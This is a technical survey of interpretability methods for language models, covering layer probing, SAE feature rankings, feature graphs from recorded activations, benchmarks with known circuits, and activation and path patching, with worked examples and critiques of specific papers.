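Researchers sometimes train probes on every layer and treat the order in which concepts become decodable as the order in which the model computes them. The best-known example is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which studied BERT, an early language model from Google. Traditional language software first labels parts of speech, then works out the grammar, and later determines who did what to whom and which words refer to the same thing. Probes on BERT's layers succeeded in much the same order.

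Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer for a task is

Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

They also trained a probe on all layers at once and looked at which layers it weighted most heavily. The two methods put the tasks in broadly the same order but at different layers. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvement to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

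The expected layer therefore depends on the mix of examples. Suppose 90% of one task's examples become decodable in layer 2 and the rest in layer 20. The task's expected layer is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, so it seems to come before a task whose examples all become decodable in layer 8. If half of the first task's examples became decodable only in layer 20, its expected layer would be 11 and the order would reverse, even though the network is the same.

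Later work questioned the ordering, including *Does BERT rediscover a classical NLP pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022). *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) considers what else could affect the apparent order. Diera and Scherp probed three newer models for four relations between words, such as synonymy, and found no consistent order in the layers where accuracy was highest.

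The order in which probes can decode features doesn't establish which feature causes which, even if that order is reliable. The prompt determines every feature, so the information is present from the start, and a probe first succeeds when the information takes a form that this kind of probe can read. In BERT, probes labelled 89% of parts of speech correctly before the first layer had run. A probe may also succeed on an early, rough version of a concept that the model later replaces. Suppose layer 2 has a crude signal for place names, layer 6 computes each word's grammatical role, and layer 10 uses the role to compute the place feature that affects the answer. Probes would find places before roles, even though the role is a cause of the place feature that affects the answer.

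Tenney and colleagues found a possible case of this in a sentence beginning "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs". The probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place. After identifying it as the thing being smoked, they relabelled it as an organisation, in this case a sports team. This reverses the average order, in which the type of name comes before its role in the sentence. But a sequence of probe results doesn't show that the role caused the revision. Tenney and colleagues caution that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used".

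### Why recordings leave the effect of an intervention open

Researchers often use observation to choose which features to intervene on. For example, they rank features by their correlation with a behaviour, then ablate or amplify the top ones. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied what researchers can learn from such rankings about the effects of the interventions.

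Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. FDFI, a statistical method for ranking features by importance, selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability to 35.3%, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the second ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required FDFI to do worse than their own method on the task, so it doesn't show how often a feature's rank fails to match the effect of ablating it.

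Their own method estimates the effect of an intervention from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes. Let H be the activations on a prompt, F(H) the output, and Δ(H) the researcher's edit to the activations. The *intervention attribution* is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where ∇F is the gradient and E is the average over prompts.

Guo and colleagues prove that recordings of activations and outputs generally do not determine α. The proof takes the true function F and constructs another that fits the recordings equally well:

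F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁).

Here x₁ is one recorded activation vector, and ζ is a direction at right angles to every difference between recorded vectors. The added term is zero on every recorded prompt, so we can't use the recordings to distinguish F from F′. But F and F′ respond differently to any edit with a component along ζ.

Suppose a researcher records activations (h₁, h₂) of (0, 0) on one prompt and (1, 0) on another, with outputs 0 and 1 respectively. The function h₁ fits these data, and so does h₁ + t·h₂ for any number t. Adding one to h₂ changes the output by t, which could be positive, negative or zero. Correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients are all computed from these recordings, so none of them can determine t.

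The proposition applies when an edit moves the activations in a direction that the recordings do not cover. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences between the prompts in a group cover at most ten dimensions, and almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. A larger and more varied set of prompts could cover every dimension, and then the proposition would not apply. Anyone who has the model's weights can also resolve the ambiguity by computing the gradient directly.

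### Three sources of error

A linear probe gives its own prediction of an intervention's effect, which is the probe's coefficient times the average change in the feature. Guo and colleagues call this the *probe-implied change*, ρ, and prove that its difference from α has exactly three parts:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

The table shows their example of each.

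| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | h is −1 or 1, equally often | h³ | Add 1 to h | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | h₁ and h₂ are always equal | h₂ | Add 1 to h₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | h is 0 or 2, equally often | h²/4 | Set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The *Stein residual* comes from curvature. A straight line through the two recorded points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. The *omitted-variable term* arises when a feature varies together with other activations that the edit doesn't change, as in the two-neuron network at the start of this section.

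The *edit–gradient covariance* is non-zero when the output tends to be more sensitive, or less sensitive, to a change on prompts that receive larger edits. Setting h to 0 changes nothing where h is already 0, but makes a large change where h is 2, which is also where the output is most sensitive. In this example the ablation lowers the output by 0.5 on average, so the probe is right and the gradient overestimates the effect. The attribution α is accurate for small edits but can be wrong for large ones.

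### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested four model-SAE pairs on tasks such as recalling capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. The second column of the table compares the size of α with the probe's coefficient when the edit adds one unit of the feature's direction. The last two columns show how often the gradient and the probe correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the answer's score.

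| Model | Median size of α relative to the probe's coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe scores worse than a coin flip because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero effect as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero effect for any feature that is inactive there, whereas the ablation removes the feature from every token except the first.

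A fairer comparison leaves out the cases where either prediction is close to zero. By the paper's counts, that leaves 331 combinations of a feature and a task, and the probe-implied change has the same sign as α in 217 of them (66%). Probes that average over all the prompt's tokens rarely predict zero, but their sign still differed from α's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe. So reading only one token explains much of the probe's poor score, but not all of it.

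The gradient also has limits. It almost exactly matched the effect of very small steering edits, but a gradient should do that by definition, so the ablations are a harder test. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient was off by more than half for most of the FDFI-selected features.

They also used each method to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated those features on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. The gradient-chosen sets also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but that advantage was not statistically clear.

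### From effects on the output to edges between features

These experiments measure how a feature affects the model's answer, while an edge in a feature graph describes how one feature affects another. The non-identification argument still applies if we replace the output with a later feature B. The proof requires a smooth function, so B should be the feature's value before the SAE applies its activation threshold. Recordings of an earlier layer and of B don't determine how B responds when a researcher changes feature A in a direction the recordings don't cover.

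The three sources of error also apply to probes. For example, if A has a near-copy in the same layer and only the copy affects B, a probe can predict B from A even though A has no effect on B.

The percentages do not apply to edges between features, because Guo and colleagues did not measure effects on other features. An effect on the output is also weak evidence about individual edges. A might strongly affect B, yet the answer could barely change if another feature compensates. α includes every route from the edited layer to the output, so a non-zero value does not identify which later features A affects directly.

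### When assumptions can replace an intervention

Joshi and colleagues judge interpretability claims by Pearl's rule that evidence at one level of the causal hierarchy is not enough to establish claims at the next. In their refusal example, a successful probe on a layer does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier concept might affect both the layer's activations and the refusal. Likewise, an intervention that changes how often the model refuses does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

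Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, since some readers but not others take a word like "encodes" to be causal.

Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because observation can identify the effects of some interventions when combined with the right assumptions. The adjustment formula identified such an effect for the country and capital features because the researcher already knew the causal graph.

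Guo and colleagues give another example. If the activations are jointly normal and vary in every direction, regressing the output on all of them gives the average gradient exactly, however curved the function is. If h in the first row of the table of examples followed a standard normal distribution instead of taking only the values −1 and 1, regressing h³ on h would give a slope of 3, which is also the average slope of the curve.

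Joshi and colleagues allow for this when they explain *identifiability*, which depends on both the data and the assumptions. But they also write that associational evidence cannot distinguish a cause from a hidden common cause, as interventions can. This is true when there are only two correlated variables and we assume nothing more about their distribution. If we assume causal faithfulness, recordings of more variables can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause, as in the earlier example where "say Beijing" affected the score for "Beijing".

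A probe can therefore support a claim about an intervention if the researcher states the necessary assumptions and has reason to believe them. These assumptions are hard to defend in a language model. The adjustment formula requires a complete list of common causes. The regression requires normally distributed activations and more prompts than activations, counting every token position the researcher might edit.

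## How accurate are feature graphs built from recorded activations?

Measuring a feature graph's accuracy requires comparing the graph with something other than the recordings that produced it. A researcher can change a feature inside the network and check whether the features it points to in the graph also change, or run the method on a network whose circuit is already known. Several published methods build graphs from recordings, but few of their tests check individual edges in either way.

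### Coactivation graphs

Deng and colleagues built each of their graphs from a single prompt. The prompt for the capital of China first gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as examples, and had about 32 words and punctuation marks. They drew an arrow between two features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if the features' activations along the prompt had a correlation above 0.9.

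With so few tokens, the correlation mostly shows whether two features fire on the same words. Suppose a feature in layer 3 and a feature in layer 4 each fire only on the word "China". Their correlation is exactly 1, regardless of how strongly each fires or whether one affects the other. If the second feature also fires equally strongly on one other token, the correlation drops to 0.70 and the graph has no arrow between them.

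The method also misses effects between tokens. Suppose a feature on the word "China" activates a next-layer feature on the prompt's final token through attention, and neither fires anywhere else. Their correlation across 32 tokens is −0.03. Edges like this one are important because a model has to move information about the country to the final token to answer.

When Deng and colleagues ablated the resulting clusters, usually only two or three per prompt had a large effect on the model's predictions. For questions about countries, they then chose the clusters whose removal changed the answer in the expected way, for example from Beijing to the capitals of other countries. Because the ablations helped select the clusters, they can't also serve as an independent test of them.

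A second experiment was more independent because it used new wording and no examples. Deng and colleagues set the cluster for one concept to zero, amplified the cluster for another, and checked whether the model answered as if the prompt had been about the second concept. When they turned off the China cluster and amplified the Nigeria cluster, the model's top answer to a question about China's language was "English". They did the same with relations such as "capital" and "currency". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

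| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing a verb (past tense, synonym and so on) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These results are good evidence that the country and translation clusters contain features the model uses, but they are not evidence about the arrows. Deng and colleagues changed every feature in a cluster at once and measured the model's answer, so any graph that grouped the same features together would have led to the same results, even if every arrow were reversed.

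The clusters outperformed single features. Deng and colleagues got success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% for facts about countries when they used only the most influential feature for each country or relation. Comparing the clusters with equally large groups of features chosen without a graph, such as all the features that fire on "China", would show whether the correlations between layers contribute anything.

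### Correlated pairs under ablation

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared every pair of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer. They used activations recorded on 10 million tokens of varied text. This much text avoids the problem of very short prompts, but many features are so rare that data remain scarce. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of the pairs fired together ten times or fewer.

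To check whether correlated features affect each other, Balcells and colleagues took inputs on which both features fired, set the earlier one to zero, held everything else constant, and measured the average change in the later one. The correlation between two features was only weakly related to the size of this effect. The researchers concluded that their graph often reflects causal relationships but "should primarily be considered correlational".

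Many of the strongest correlations came from features that the network passes along. One feature for panic and anxiety had a close counterpart in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. Balcells and colleagues think the residual stream probably carries such features forward unchanged, in which case the causal edges between them are real but uninformative.

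They also looked for features that combine earlier ones, using a measure they call *necessity*, which is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does. A feature for Estonia in layer 2 had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two features in layer 1, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This resembles an AND gate, in which the later feature fires only if both earlier ones do. But the same numbers would appear if the word "Estonia" triggered all three features separately.

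*Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example of how high necessity can mislead. Its "parent" and "child" features come from the same dictionary, and the parent represents a broader concept than the child. One supposed child fired only where its parent was active, but the parent was barely active there and the texts were unrelated to the parent's concept.

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab and colleagues used a different method that fits all the edges together. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks and recorded the activations at layer 12 of 24, averaged over the tokens of each question. They then used an SAE with 256 features to represent each recording with exactly 13 active features. They kept the 64 most often active features and fitted a separate graph for each benchmark.

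Let C be a table of activations with one row per question and one column per feature. The method looks for a 64 × 64 table of weights W that minimises

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W), with h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64.

The method predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the others, and the weight Wᵢⱼ stands for an arrow from feature i to feature j. The first term is the prediction error. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours graphs with few edges. In the third, W∘W contains the squared weights, and h(W) is zero only if the graph has no cycles.

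All 64 features come from the same layer, where none can affect another within a forward pass, so the direction of each arrow comes entirely from this fit. Meherab and colleagues attribute h(W) to the DAGMA algorithm, but the formula is from NOTEARS, which can reverse arrows when the features are rescaled.

The penalty doesn't fully rule out cycles either. In the fitted graphs, h(W) was between 0.0005 and 0.0006, which Meherab and colleagues treat as zero. But two features joined by arrows of weight 0.1 in both directions add 0.1² × 0.1² = 0.0001 to h(W), so a graph with five such pairs could have a value of 0.0005.

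The three graphs have 226 to 260 edges. To test them, Meherab and colleagues introduced the *Causal Fidelity Score*. They pick 20 features with many outgoing arrows and 20 at random, "ablate" each one, and measure the average change Δ in the features its arrows point to. The score is the average ratio of Δ for a feature in the first group to Δ for one in the second. It was 5.65 for their method, 3.38 when the first group was chosen by how much features varied, 2.48 when it was chosen by how strongly they fired, and 1.03 when it was chosen at random.

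These ablations take place in the fitted model, not in GPT-2. The paper defines the effect of ablating feature i as

Δᵢ = (1/|Dᵢ|) Σ ‖[CW]ⱼ with cᵢ = 0 − [CW]ⱼ‖₁,

where the sum runs over Dᵢ, the features j for which Wᵢⱼ is greater than 0.01. [CW]ⱼ is the fitted model's prediction for feature j on every question. Setting feature i to zero removes its contribution to that prediction, which is its activation times Wᵢⱼ. Activations are never negative, so the formula simplifies to

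Δᵢ = (total activation of feature i) × (average of its outgoing weights above 0.01).

Both factors can be computed from the fitted graph without running GPT-2 again, so nothing GPT-2 does under an intervention could change the score. If A and B have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, a graph with A → B fits as well as one with B → A. In either graph, ablating the feature at the start of the arrow changes the other feature, so this test would confirm whichever arrow was fitted.

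The score also favours features with many outgoing arrows by design. If a random feature has no outgoing arrows, its Δ is zero, so the method divides by 0.001 and caps the ratio at 10. Meherab and colleagues call their score a lower bound because many of the ratios reached this cap. But if half the pairs reached the cap and the rest averaged only 1.3, the score would be 5.65. They suggest choosing random features only from those with outgoing arrows, which would be fairer but would still not test GPT-2.

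Meherab and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is linear, that they studied one layer of one language model, and that their comparison methods are simplified versions of published ones. They describe the graphs as partial evidence rather than a complete explanation. The LogiQA prompts may have been missing their passages, which the benchmark stores in a separate field, because the chart of prompt lengths shows almost no words for LogiQA. If so, GPT-2 had almost nothing to reason about, yet LogiQA had the highest score of the three benchmarks.

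Graphs within one layer can still be useful if the arrows mean something other than causation. In *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an arrow points from a broad feature to a more specific one. The method compares whole sets of parents instead of adding arrows one at a time. On artificial data with 24 features, it recovered every feature's parents and rejected all 32 decoys, some of which were only correlated. The data suited the method, which looks for parents that fire whenever the child does, because a child could fire only when all its parents did.

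The correct version of this kind of graph isn't known for a real language model, so Shen and colleagues checked relations sampled from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B in three other ways. They tested whether each relation held on new data, whether the child added information beyond its parents, and whether a language model rated the relation as meaningful. About 70% of the sampled relations passed all three checks, compared with 41% for a similar search on an ordinary SAE. These checks measure how well the graph organises concepts and don't test whether one feature affects another.

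### Networks with known circuits

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits for testing methods that find circuits. Most of them start from a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A tool called Tracr compiles the program into a transformer. The program determines which attention heads and MLPs the computation uses and which connections between them matter.

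A compiled transformer is too artificial for a realistic test, since most of its weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new transformer to do the same computation in the same places. They assigned each working component of the compiled network to a component of the new one and trained the new network on three goals:

- It should give the right answers.
- If a researcher replaces the activation of an assigned component with its value from another input, the output should change just as it does in the compiled network.
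- If a researcher does the same to any other component, the output should not change.

The 16 main networks were trained until they met the last two goals on every validation example. The known circuit therefore comes from interventions, even when researchers use it to judge an observational method.

Another network does the sentence-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, in which the model must supply the right name. Here, too, researchers imposed the circuit on the network. Gupta and colleagues trained it, with six layers of four heads each, to follow a simplified version of the circuit from that study.

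The circuits used as the reference may not be entirely correct. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of replacing their activations, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They consider errors in the circuits a possible explanation, but also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

### CircuitLasso on known circuits

Yin and colleagues tested their regression method, CircuitLasso, on the 16 main networks and the sentence-completion network. They recorded the outputs of the attention and MLP steps and averaged them over tokens. They then predicted each component from all the earlier ones by minimising

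‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

H contains the recorded activations in the order the model computes them, and A contains the regression weights. The method fixes every weight from a later component to an earlier one at zero.

The second term, the lasso's penalty, sets small weights to exactly zero. With a single predictor and both variables scaled to variance 1, the lasso weight is the correlation reduced towards zero by a fixed amount that depends on λ. If that amount is 0.1, a correlation of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.7, and a correlation of 0.05 gives no edge. The lasso therefore removes weak dependencies, whatever their origin, and keeps strong ones, including those that come from a hidden common cause.

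Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and with a refined version called EAP-ig. They counted each missed or wrongly added edge as an error. Across all 17 networks, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig and 3.61 for EAP. It averaged 16 seconds per network, compared with 49 for EAP-ig and 34 for EAP.

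Yin and colleagues describe this as comparable accuracy with much less computation. They emphasise that they do not claim statistical equivalence, though CircuitLasso and EAP-ig made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 main networks.

But every method had low accuracy. The 16 main networks have 53 true edges altogether. The totals below sum the paper's counts for each network, averaged over three trials.

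| Method | True edges found, of 53 | False edges added | Errors per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 22.7 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| EAP-ig | 26.7 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| EAP | 17.3 | 13.7 | 3.1 |
| A graph without edges | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

CircuitLasso found 43% of the true edges, and about three-quarters of the edges it drew were correct. It found no true edges in four of the networks, and none of the three methods recovered a complete circuit in any network. Error counts look low mainly because the circuits are small. Nine of the 16 have only two edges, so a graph without edges would have only two errors.

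The sentence-completion network was harder. CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on it and EAP made about 12, as inferred from the difference between the averages over 17 networks and over 16. This is the largest circuit-finding task in the comparison and the only one based on a circuit from a language model, so the ranking on small programs may not hold for larger tasks.

A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso reduced the average number of errors across all 17 networks to 2.84, the lowest of any method, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version. Fitting a linear model to a nonlinear network therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of missed edges.

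These results are the best evidence so far that observation can find edges when the order of computation is known. CircuitLasso produced fewer false edges than either gradient method without overwriting any activations, although its recordings included the altered prompts that the other methods use. The test provides no evidence about whether observation can determine an edge's direction, because every method received the directions in advance.

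The benchmark may also make false edges less likely than in an ordinary language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, their training makes components outside the circuit constant across the task's inputs. A component that never varies can't correlate with anything, which gives a regression no basis for connecting it. In an ordinary model, many features vary with the prompt and correlate with the answer without affecting it.

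Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso only with gradient methods, not with ACDC, which patches edges and measures the result. Their results therefore don't show how CircuitLasso compares with actual patching. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC did significantly better than EAP but was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-ig. They also found that the gradients in these networks were very small, which may explain why EAP did poorly in their tests.

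The speed advantage also depends on the task. CircuitLasso fits weights between every pair of recorded locations, so its running time grows with the square of the number of locations. EAP-ig's running time depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the prompts. Regression therefore has the largest speed advantage when prompts are long and few locations are recorded.

### Learning from circuits that are already known

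In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on 25 benchmark cases with known circuits, then used it to score the edges in 16 cases it had not seen. The network's inputs include gradients as well as activations on original and altered prompts, so the method is not purely observational.

The accuracy measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The median across the 16 cases was 0.946, and it fell to 0.926 without the connections that let the learner combine information about different edges.

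A high AUROC is compatible with the low recovery rates in the previous comparison. Suppose three of a network's 100 possible edges are true. With an AUROC of 0.95, an average of 5% of the 97 false edges, or about five, score higher than a true edge. A graph made from the three highest-scoring edges could therefore miss every true edge.

Tan and colleagues also explain why scoring edges separately can give wrong results. When two edges lead into the same component, changing both can have a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. For example, if "say Beijing" fires only when both the China feature and the capital feature do, removing either one stops it from firing, and removing the other as well has no further effect. A linear regression cannot represent this interaction because it assigns each edge a fixed weight.

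Tan and colleagues' approach needs known circuits to learn from. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer, and they limit their conclusions to these artificial cases.

### From components to SAE features

The benchmark's nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on it, because each network performs only one task and contains too few features for a meaningful result. CircuitLasso's accuracy figures therefore do not apply directly to graphs of sparse autoencoder features.

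Yin and colleagues nevertheless used the method on SAE features in GPT-2 small. They recorded the activations of 32,768 features per layer on 8,551 sentences that linguists had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Predicting one layer's features from those of the layer before requires more than a billion weights. There are almost four times as many predictors as sentences, so different sets of weights can fit the recordings equally well, and the penalty determines which set the method returns.

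The last step in the graph is a probe that uses the final layer's features to predict linguists' acceptability labels rather than GPT-2's output. It was right on 72.8% of new sentences. A version with a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weights was right on 69.1%, so the features added less than four percentage points. Yin and colleagues traced their graph backwards from the features with the largest weights in this probe.

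In the first of two tests of the graph, they ablated features in GPT-2 and found that the selected features accounted for the acceptability prediction about as well as those chosen by SHIFT, an intervention-based method. Like the experiments on coactivation clusters, this tests how a set of features affects an output.

In the second, they removed individual edges by setting their regression weights to zero. Like the ablations behind the Causal Fidelity Score, this changes only the fitted model. It shows which weights the regression's prediction depends on, but GPT-2's output would be the same whichever weights they deleted.

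Yin and colleagues warn against reading the regression weights as exact causal effects, but they argue that a real dependency will normally produce a non-zero weight. This supports using regression to shortlist possible edges, but it doesn't justify inferring a real edge from a non-zero weight, which is what a reader of the finished graph needs to do.

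## How does activation patching settle the direction of an edge?

Three causal models fit a correlation of 0.8 between features A and B equally well: A drives B, B drives A, or a hidden feature H drives both. The models differ in what happens when a researcher sets A or B to 1.

| Model | Average of B after setting A to 1 | Average of A after setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 0.8 | 0 |
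| B drives A | 0 | 0.8 |
| H drives both | 0 | 0 |

Changing A is enough to show whether A affects B. If B doesn't respond, changing B distinguishes the other two models.

When A comes from an earlier layer than B, patching B can't change A within the same forward pass, so we know the result of the second experiment in advance. If A did change, the likely cause would be a bug in the code. The size of the forward effect is therefore the informative result, because it shows whether the edge exists and how strong it is.

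The forward effect may be smaller than the slope estimated from recordings. Suppose each unit of A raises B by 0.3, and a hidden common cause accounts for the rest of their relationship. Regressing B on A might give a slope of 0.8, but patching A would give 0.3.

### Patching a single feature

Let A be a China feature in layer 3 and B a "say a capital" feature in layer 15. To test whether A affects B on the prompt "The capital city of China is", a researcher replaces A's activation with its value on "The capital city of Nigeria is".

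Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as part of the model. They write a layer's activation vector as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the coefficient of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the SAE's error. The right-hand side equals x exactly, so substituting it for x has no effect until the researcher changes a coefficient. The experiment then has five steps.

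1. Run the Nigeria prompt and record A's coefficient at the country's token, say 0.
2. Run the China prompt and record A's coefficient at the same position, say 6. Also record the other coefficients, the error ε, and the value of B at the last token, say 2.5.
3. Run the China prompt again as far as layer 3. Replace the 6 with 0, but keep the other coefficients and ε.
4. Add up the terms to get a new activation vector, and let the model compute the remaining layers from it.
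5. Apply layer 15's SAE and read B. If B is now 1.9, the effect of the patch is

B(x | do(A = 0)) − B(x) = 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to subtracting 6v_A from the original activation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses this shortcut in an image model to keep the SAE's reconstruction error separate from the feature's effect.

Keeping the error matters because it can be larger than the edit. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. At 10%, the error is typically about a third as large as the activation's deviation from its average, since √0.1 is about 0.32. If a researcher decoded the features without the error, B could change even if A's coefficient stayed at 6.

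It also helps to measure B before the SAE applies its activation threshold, because a feature that stays below the threshold has an activation of 0 with and without the patch, even if the patch moved it closer to firing.

### Repeating a run exactly

The experiment compares two runs of the same prompt that differ only in the patch. This comparison is impossible in most sciences. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) notes that nobody can observe one set of noise values under two different interventions, so claims about how the two outcomes are related can't be tested.

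Researchers in other fields therefore compare groups. If B equals 0.8A plus noise with a variance of 0.36, they could estimate the effect by setting A to 0 in one group and 1 in another, then subtracting the group averages. With the same noise, they would need about 29,000 cases in each group to detect an effect as small as 0.01 at two standard errors. In a neural network, researchers can measure the effect on one prompt exactly, apart from rounding, by running it once with each value of A. They still need many prompts, but only because the effect can vary between them.

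Exact repetition also prevents hidden common causes from distorting the result. These causes depend on the prompt and earlier computations, which are the same in both runs. If A and B are correlated only because H drives both, H keeps its value when the researcher patches A, and B doesn't change.

### Total and direct effects

A change in B after patching A may have passed through other features on the way. Let A, B and C come from layers 4, 8 and 12, with

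B = 0.5A + 1, C = 0.3A + 0.8B.

Suppose A is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the other one. The table shows three ways to change the original run.

| Change | A | B | C | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | |
| Patch A and let B respond | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| Patch A but hold B at 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| Leave A alone but set B to 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.6 |

Ordinary patching gives the total effect, −2.8. Holding B at its original value leaves only the direct effect, −1.2. The last row isolates the effect through B by setting B to 1, the value it takes after A is patched. The two parts add up to the total because the model is linear. They would not if C were the product of A and B, since the total and direct effects would both be −12 and the effect through B would be −8.

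*Path patching* measures such routes in a real network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how attention heads in GPT-2 small affect one another. To test the path from a sender to a receiver, they record all activations on an original prompt and a second prompt. They then run the original prompt with the sender's value replaced by its value from the second prompt and every other attention head frozen at its original value, and save the value the receiver takes. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one, and measure the change in the output.

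The original form of path patching recomputes the MLPs instead of freezing them, so a "direct" path from one head to another may pass through an MLP. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of paths. A researcher names the paths they think matter, removes the contribution of all the others, and checks how closely the result matches the original model.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two circuits that only path patching can tell apart. In one, A affects C entirely through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A, B or C one at a time gives the same results for both circuits.

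Whether one SAE feature affects another directly depends heavily on which other features the graph includes. If the graph includes the full dictionary and error term for the residual stream at every layer, holding all of layer 5 fixed blocks every route from layer 4 to layer 12, so direct edges can only join neighbouring layers. If the graph includes only a few features per layer, an effect of a layer 4 feature on a layer 12 feature may appear as a direct edge.

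Marks and colleagues measure an edge by its effect on the model's output, which they estimate from gradients instead of patching each edge. If C were the output in the example, the edge from A to B would have a weight of −1.6, although B falls by 2. An edge can therefore have a weight near zero even if the earlier feature strongly affects the later one, because the later one barely affects the output.

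### Choosing the replacement value

A researcher can replace an activation with zero (*zero ablation*), with its average over a set of prompts (*mean ablation*), or with its value on another prompt (*resample ablation*). These can give different results for the same edge. Suppose A equals 5 on a fifth of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1, and B = max(0, A − 0.5). On a prompt where A is 0, zero ablation leaves B at 0, mean ablation raises B to 0.5, and resample ablation gives either 0 or 4.5, depending on the other prompt.

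| Replacement for A | Change in B where A is 5 | Change in B where A is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4.5 | 0 |
| Mean | −4.0 | +0.5 |
| Value from a random prompt | −3.6 on average | +0.9 on average |

Zero ablation can't reveal the edge on prompts where A is already inactive. Mean ablation sets A to 1 and B to 0.5 on those prompts, although neither feature takes these values in an ordinary run. Resampling uses only values that A takes in ordinary runs, but its effect varies from one draw to the next.

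Heimersheim and Nanda consider zero an arbitrary value for most activations. It is less arbitrary for an SAE feature, which is zero whenever it is inactive. Marks and colleagues set features to zero when they have only one prompt.

A researcher can also control which information the patch changes by choosing the second prompt. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in" to find where the model processes the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the original sentence would instead find where the model processes the language. But if a feature has the same value on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, so the lack of an effect is not evidence against an edge.

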